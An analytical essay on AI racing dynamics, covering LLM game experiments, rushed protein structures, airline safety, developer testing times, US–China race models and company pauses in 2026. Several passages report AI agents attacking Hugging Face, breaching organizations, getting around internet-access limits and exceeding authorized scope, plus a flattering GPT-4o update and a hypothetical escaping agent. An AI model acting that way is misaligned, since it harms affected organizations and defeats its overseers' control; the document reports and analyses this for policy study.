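The table shows how often players were unsafe at each maximum risk, for the five models with a full breakdown. The first row is the prediction of an evolutionary model of this game at its standard setting. The figures for people exclude the first round.

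| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these models switched to safety at 90%, although the evolutionary model predicted a switch there. After seeing the data, Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human pattern only by assuming much weaker selection and more random changes of strategy.

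Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, did switch sharply, from being unsafe on nearly every move at the lowest risk to almost none at the highest. That is close to the best a pair of players can do, since at the lowest risk two players who are always unsafe average 61 points each, compared with 59 if both are safe. But a model playing against a copy of itself faces a rival that tends to make the same choices, which a company can't count on.

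People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the play into eleven patterns. All eleven appeared among people, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's play fell into three. When the instructions assigned a model the most risk-willing of six characters instead of the most cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company's instructions could therefore matter more than its choice of model.

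The models may not have understood the game well. When Pham and colleagues questioned an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) covered a wider range of situations with 1,535 written scenarios, such as a defense minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The 15 models tested failed to choose the action that was best for both sides combined in 39% of their answers. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. These were single answers with nothing at stake, so they are better evidence of what a model would advise than of what a competitor would do.

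### Rushed protein structures

Some of the best evidence from real competition comes from biology, where the first team to publish a discovery gets more of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the protein's structure that fits the resulting data. It then deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on measures such as how much detail the data show and how well the model fits the data. Hill and Stein use these scores to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

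They had no direct measure of how much competition a team expected, so they estimated how attractive each protein had looked at the outset. They used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th, using about 16,000 structures that were the first of their kind.

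Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to solve the more promising proteins. Scientists finished these projects more than two months sooner. The average project took about 21 months from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The structures of the more promising proteins were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three quarters of the others.

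Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why work on promising proteins was of poorer quality. Controlling for the size and complexity of the molecule barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also studied federally funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who publish only about a fifth of them in journals. These groups have less reason to race, and the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in their work. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been just as strong. In a survey that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, researchers in several fields also reported that they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when competition was intense.

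The evidence is stronger for quality than for speed. Among projects led by the same scientist, about three quarters of the quality gap remains, but the difference in time shrinks by more than a third and is no longer statistically significant.

Later work recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that since 1971 scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion improving structures that racing had made worse, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty about the cost of an experiment. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take longer. An AI developer that rushed a dangerous system might not get the chance to fix it afterward.

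Scientists rushed even though the archive's quality scores are public, so being able to measure quality isn't enough to prevent rushing if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. The reward doesn't have to be enormous, either. In a companion study, the same economists estimated that the paper that came second received only about a fifth fewer citations than if it had come first.

### Airlines after deregulation

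Competition does not always lower quality in this way. In 1978 the US Congress began to remove federal control over airlines' fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and fares fell. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling too, although many people had feared that airlines would save money on maintenance and training. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one passenger.

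Better aircraft and navigation would have made flying safer anyway, so the trend alone doesn't show that competition was harmless. In a 1990 study of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Financial pressure seems to have made some airlines less safe, though not enough to reverse the overall improvement.

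The main difference from the protein race is that Congress deregulated airline prices but left the safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set minimum standards for every airline and could ground one, so an airline that skipped a required inspection to save money risked its whole business. ValuJet, a low-cost airline, had to stop flying for more than three months in 1996 after a crash that killed 110 people.

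Airlines also bear much of the cost of their own crashes. In 1989 Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault but not after other crashes. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so regulators can learn from minor failures before such failures lead to a disaster. There is no comparable record of minor failures for the AI disasters that would harm every competitor.

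Competition did contribute to disaster in another part of the aviation industry. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work on the plane's safety certification.

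### Testing times at AI developers

AI developers are more like Boeing than an airline, because they do most of their own safety testing and largely decide how long it lasts. The most detailed public accounts of testing times cover OpenAI between 2022 and 2025.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. It has not published comparable figures for every later model, but outside testers sometimes disclose how long they had. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, and warned that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

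Press reports describe much shorter testing periods. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models, compared with several months in the past. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

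OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the timing. It told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

The figures of six months and one week measure different things, because the six months included work to improve GPT-4, while the week covered only a set of tests. GPT-4o also succeeded a model that the public had used for more than a year, so OpenAI already knew a good deal about how such a model behaved. Automation could also explain part of the drop. It is a less convincing answer to the tester who needed two months, because people find some problems only when they have had time to look for them.

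The link between competition and cutting corners is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from unnamed sources. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date with Google in mind. It had tested GPT-4 for months when it had no close competitor. But this evidence covers only a few launches by one company, and its testing methods changed over the same period.

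Outsiders often can't check a developer's testing when a model comes out. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. The company told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model and considered the release experimental.

More testing time would not help if a company ignored what its testers found. OpenAI said in May 2025 that some of its expert testers had told it before a GPT-4o update that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but it released the update anyway. The updated model flattered users.

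## Races between states

No court or higher government can make two powerful states keep an agreement. If the United States and China signed a treaty to slow down AI and one of them cheated, the other could only respond with measures of its own, such as sanctions or a faster AI program.

States also care more than firms do about how they compare with their rivals. A company with rising profits can usually tolerate a competitor whose profits rise faster. A state with a growing economy may still worry that a faster-growing rival will turn the extra wealth into weapons. Losing can also be much worse for a state, because it can mean conquest rather than bankruptcy.

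In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others arm in response, and all can end up less secure even if none wanted a war. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defense and when states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI systems are hard to tell apart. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's power grid can also find similar flaws in another country's grid. A rival that sees only a new data center can't know which use its owner intends.

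### Acceleration and sabotage

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two countries builds AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B from using AGI once it spreads. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than 0.5. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

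Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains a country 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 20, they could both hold back, but each would need to be at least 80% confident that the other was doing so. If c is 40, 40% would be enough. Whatever c is, a country does better to accelerate if its rival is certain to, because the rival will make AGI dangerous for both anyway.

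Restraint becomes easier if the countries choose repeatedly and AGI could arrive in any round. Suppose c is 10, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and the countries' other earnings don't depend on their pace. If one country accelerates, the other notices and both accelerate from then on. The first country has a 10% chance of gaining 16 from its head start, an expected gain of 1.6, but it will eventually lose the full 10. With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint unless AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving in the next round.

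*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a bleaker result. In its one-shot game between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

A concern for relative power is enough to produce this kind of outcome. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two states' economies each grow by 4% a year if they cooperate, and that sabotage takes 2 points off the rival's growth and half a point off the saboteur's own. A state that cared only about its own growth would leave its rival alone. But suppose each state values a point of lead over its rival as much as a point of its own growth. A state that sabotages a passive rival then gets 3.5% growth and a lead of 1.5 points, for a score of 5, compared with 4 for cooperating. The victim scores 0.5 if it does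 nothing and 1.5 if it retaliates. Both states therefore choose sabotage, and each grows by 1.5%. With these figures, a state gains from sabotage whenever it gives a point of lead more than a third of the weight it gives a point of growth.

Root finds that repetition makes competition worse instead of better. The prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the chance to strike first also make it worse. Cooperation becomes possible in his model only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

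### When a moratorium serves a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control, and an escape harms both states. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe but is less likely to win.

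The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad losing control would be, and how uncertain the outcome of the race is. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from losing control, C, relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. If the states are level, each will pause if its rival does, provided C is at least W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about the outcome. C must be higher for a state to pause while its rival races.

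The table gives both thresholds for level states, calculated from their formulas. Between the two, the game is a stag hunt.

| | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the prize, σ = 0.1** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A state with a clear lead may pause while the follower races. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does. The follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C is above 3.6, both states pause, whereas two evenly matched states with the same C might still race.

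A government's choice depends heavily on how much worse it thinks the disaster would be than losing. In a winner-takes-all race, a government that thought foreign domination was as bad as extinction would set C at 0 and race, while one that thought extinction was far worse could easily have a C above 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C has been rising since 2023. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the new government institutes for testing AI. The evidence about governments is weaker than this list suggests. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his AI plan that July had "Winning the Race" in its title.

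The model's assumptions about pausing are also favorable. In the model, even if both states pause, one of them still wins a safe superintelligence, so the moratorium is only a delay and does the world no harm. A ban that might last for decades would offer each state much less.

### Deploying first despite the risk

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why even the risk of an enormous shared disaster might not deter states from racing to deploy AGI. In its model, AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it first, works safely with probability π and otherwise does damage of D to each state. Deploying it costs I. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected damage, so D cancels out when a state compares them, and the state prefers to lead if V exceeds I/π.

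Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and D is 200. Each state will deploy as soon as AGI is worth 12.5, but the leader breaks even only at 62.5, and the two states together only at 112.5. The paper calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 40, the leader can expect to lose 18 and the follower 40. Both would prefer that nobody deployed it, but each would rather deploy first and lose 18 than lose 40 as the follower.

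A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even less reason to wait. In this example, if it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, it will deploy even if AGI is worth almost nothing, to prevent the rival from going first.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't launch a first strike normally survives, so the damage from a nuclear war is only a reason not to strike. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 62.5 before a state launched it, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

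The paper's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Abraham and Roussel and their co-authors let both states hold back, so a bigger disaster can make restraint attractive in their models. The preemption model best describes the last stage of a race, when both states have a dangerous system ready. It is a poor guide to whether a state should start racing years earlier, but it suggests that states should make agreements before they reach the last stage.

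The model also shows why an agreement could be hard to keep at the end of the race. In the example, giving the follower 44% of the prize would remove the suicide region. But nobody could force a state with a decisive military advantage to hand over that share.

### The case for a national race

Supporters of a national race argue that AGI could give whoever controls it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. If an authoritarian government won, it could use that power to end free elections elsewhere and stay in office indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* recounts that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

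A lead could also give a state time to make its AI safer. If the United States were a year ahead of China, it could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be first, but with a two-month lead it would have to choose between fixing the model and staying ahead. Safety researchers may also need to study advanced models, in which case slowing development would slow their work too. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could even make relations between the great powers more stable.

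*Against racing to AGI* replies that making AGI obey its owners would remove only one of several dangers. A government could misuse an obedient AGI, or a rival could start a war to stop it from being completed. AI could also help armed forces find nuclear submarines, which would weaken a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. Suppose there are five independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 23%, and removing one danger would reduce it only to about 19%. A race also leaves less time to negotiate laws and treaties that might reduce the other dangers.

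Racing could also use up the time that a lead is supposed to provide. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if the country can't stop to fix it without falling behind. A lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it to work on safety, and a government that has raced for years because it fears its rival may not be.

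The paper also argues that the first country to build AGI probably couldn't dominate the rest. Military power depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture, and a better model can't quickly increase that number. A rival only slightly behind might be able to defend itself, and it could catch up by stealing the model. The paper rates AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level is needed to stop the most capable state hackers. That estimate dates from 2025 and may now be too low.

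Based on these arguments, the paper revises the payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy because racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country that thinks its rival might race should still race.

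The case against racing therefore needs further support. The paper argues that cooperation has other benefits, such as shared safety research. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country would do better to hold back when it was more than 50% confident that its rival would too. The paper also argues that a country's choice affects its rival's, because racing gives the rival a reason to race too. That seems right, though it is hard to know how much American restraint affects China's decisions. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

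### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to stop a rival without racing it. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data center. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying. Hendrycks et al. call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

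For the threat to work, rivals must be likely to notice the project and able to stop it. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and a bid that rivals stop is worth -50. The state will try unless its chance of being stopped is at least two thirds. If rivals have an 80% chance of detecting the project and a 70% chance of stopping a project they detect, the overall chance that they stop it is 56%, so the threat does not deter the state.

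Detection could become harder over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI, and that developers may learn to spread training across many sites. A rival would then have no single enormous data center to watch or attack. Sabotage might delay the most advanced projects, but it could not stop progress in algorithms and distributed training.

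The threat must also be believable. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 if its rival succeeds, but thinks that bombing the rival's data center has a 10% chance of starting a war in which it would lose 2,000. The expected loss from bombing is 200, so the country would do better not to bomb, and the rival may guess this. RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. He favors mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead.

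Escalation becomes more likely if AI makes computer systems easier to defend, because once cyberattacks and secret sabotage stop working, missiles are the only option left. A state might also bomb a building in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a forbidden model there. Each side needs to know roughly which projects the other would attack. The forbidden act is obvious with nuclear weapons, but no comparable line separates an ordinary AI model from a bid for dominance, and any line would have to move as the technology improved.

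Root's model adds to these doubts. The proposal relies on a threat that states would rarely need to carry out, but in his one-shot game they routinely sabotage each other.

These objections don't rule out a limited role for sabotage, especially if a government had good evidence that a rival was about to lose control of an AI system. A less provocative approach is to prepare for rivals' advances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. This would reduce what a country loses by being second, the loss that drives preemption in the "suicide region" model. Defenses can still alarm a rival if it can't tell them from preparations for an attack.

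### Speed and autonomous weapons

Competition between states creates the most pressure to remove human approval in weapons systems. Some warships already have guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. If one side's drones could choose targets in a second, an enemy that needed a minute would have a strong reason to automate too.

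The danger is greater when the decision could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system built to respond faster than a person could think would have given him no time to make that judgment. *Against racing to AGI* warns that faster decisions also leave leaders less time to call each other during a crisis.

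Nuclear weapons are an exception to the general pressure, at least in public policy. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines can survive an attack has time to let a person decide, so it gives up little by making this promise. It would give up more if AI made those submarines easy to find.

### Whether the United States and China want the same thing

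Some Chinese companies want to build the most advanced AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues note that opponents of a moratorium cite this announcement as evidence of a race. The Trump administration describes the competition as a race that America must win.

A company's ambitions may differ from its government's, however. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which concentrated on spreading AI through industry, health care and public services. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on the most advanced models while China focuses on putting models to use. *Against racing to AGI* cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed that it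 was racing to AGI. The paper argued that no true AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and developers still published the weights of many leading models.

This evidence is better for 2025 than for late 2026, and a secret program would leave few public traces. Adoption and advanced research are also hard to separate, because the same chips and engineers serve both. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) still considers it an open question how far China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems. The two countries seem to be competing over AI, but there is much less evidence that both governments are organizing their policies around reaching AGI first.

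Different goals may not prevent a race, because in Abraham and colleagues' model, one country that wants to race is enough to make both do so. If China could gain 70 instead of 20 by using AGI that the United States had built, accelerating alone would gain China only 6 instead of 16. That is less than the 10 it would lose by accelerating, so China would hold back if the United States did. But if the United States accelerated, both countries would lose 10 whatever China did, and China would still gain 6 by accelerating too.

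### The dialogue of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI when they met at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council described the same two measures but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, so the dialogue's American name does not mean that they were negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

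On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, but said they should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

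As either government describes it, the agreement doesn't limit what developers may build, so it does little to change the payoffs from racing. The incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, for example, the United States could explain that this was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

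The exchange on testing could matter more in the long run. Two governments that measured the same danger in the same way would be more likely to agree on whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Sharing test methods is only a first step towards that agreement, because a country can explain how it tests its models without revealing the results.

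## Whether AI companies have held back

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has limited how fast developers may advance AI, so any restraint has had to come from the companies. If the fourth premise is right that no competitor can stop alone, companies are likely to make their promises depend on what rivals do, and unlikely to stop when stopping is expensive.

### Promises that depend on rivals

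In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy on severe risks under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

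These conditions limit the damage, but the least careful developer can still lower the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because people who want to misuse AI could already use the rival's system. The cautious player in Polborn's model loosens its restrictions for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

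Anthropic had made a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise did not depend on rivals. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

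The company dropped the promise in February 2026, for a reason very close to the fourth premise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

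In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. These models are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

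Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless, which is the situation that matters most for the fourth premise. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases but does not commit to one. If every developer adopted the promise to match careful competitors, they could keep it whether they were all careful or all careless. These promises may soon matter in practice, because METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is close to the policy's threshold of 2, though the policy also requires evidence that the acceleration will continue.

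### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work alone in 2026. The table lists the main cases, drawn from the companies' statements and press reports.

| | What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, February to June** | Release of Claude Mythos | About four months | The model's skill at finding security flaws |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
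| **Anthropic, summer** | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organizations |
| **OpenAI, from September** | Training and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Agents that got around limits on internet access |
| **Anthropic, November to January** | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

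None of these pauses formally depended on rivals doing the same, but the summer's public appeals did. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The July petition "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for collective action, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. A company can easily support such an appeal because it doesn't have to slow down until others agree.

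The pauses probably did hurt the companies. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as a real competitive setback. Talk of slowing down also worried some customers, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

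Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #196* that the company had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving, so its customers waited at most about two months longer for a new version.

It is harder to tell whether rivals followed. In August, M.G. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, though no company had formally agreed to slow down. The lull ended at the beginning of September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and Google released four Gemini 4 models in the two months after OpenAI's September pause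 began. Both companies had probably started work on these models before the pause, so the launches are only weak evidence of how they responded to it.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had earlier called for a way to slow down. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers had to actually slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that more capable agents could do far more damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

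His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trained its models as well as test the finished product. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it would do regardless of what its rivals did.

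The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI expressed support within 24 hours, according to Martin. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, promised to admit evaluators too, and said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share sale. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's concern that AI is speeding up its own development, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

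Hassabis also backed the proposal. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Rivals have therefore been quicker to copy outside evaluation than to match a delay. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can improve the industry by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He considers even the best practices in this race woefully inadequate.

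The US government did not support a slowdown. A few days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

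On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Outside audits could make it harder for a company to skip safety work secretly, but they would not stop it from training its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

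### Anthropic's training delay

The delay that comes closest to voluntary restraint is Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei disclosed it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to be more confident that it would behave as intended.

The six-week pause in pretraining is almost as long as the seven weeks that a typical leading model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to safety and related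 work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He also favors a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved enough.

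OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later but did not announce a matching delay. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for those limits to rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the score. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promoted the measure as a way to coordinate a slowdown, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026). But he acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News. A model can also learn to reason better after pretraining without improving at predicting text.

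### Restraint or self-interest

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no company should ever pause alone. These pauses are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the fourth premise.

However, most of them are not strong evidence that companies will make sacrifices for everyone's safety. When a company's agents break into other organizations' computers, the company faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. Stopping to fix the problem may be in its own interest even if its rivals carry on, just as an airline may ground a faulty plane without expecting its competitors to ground theirs.

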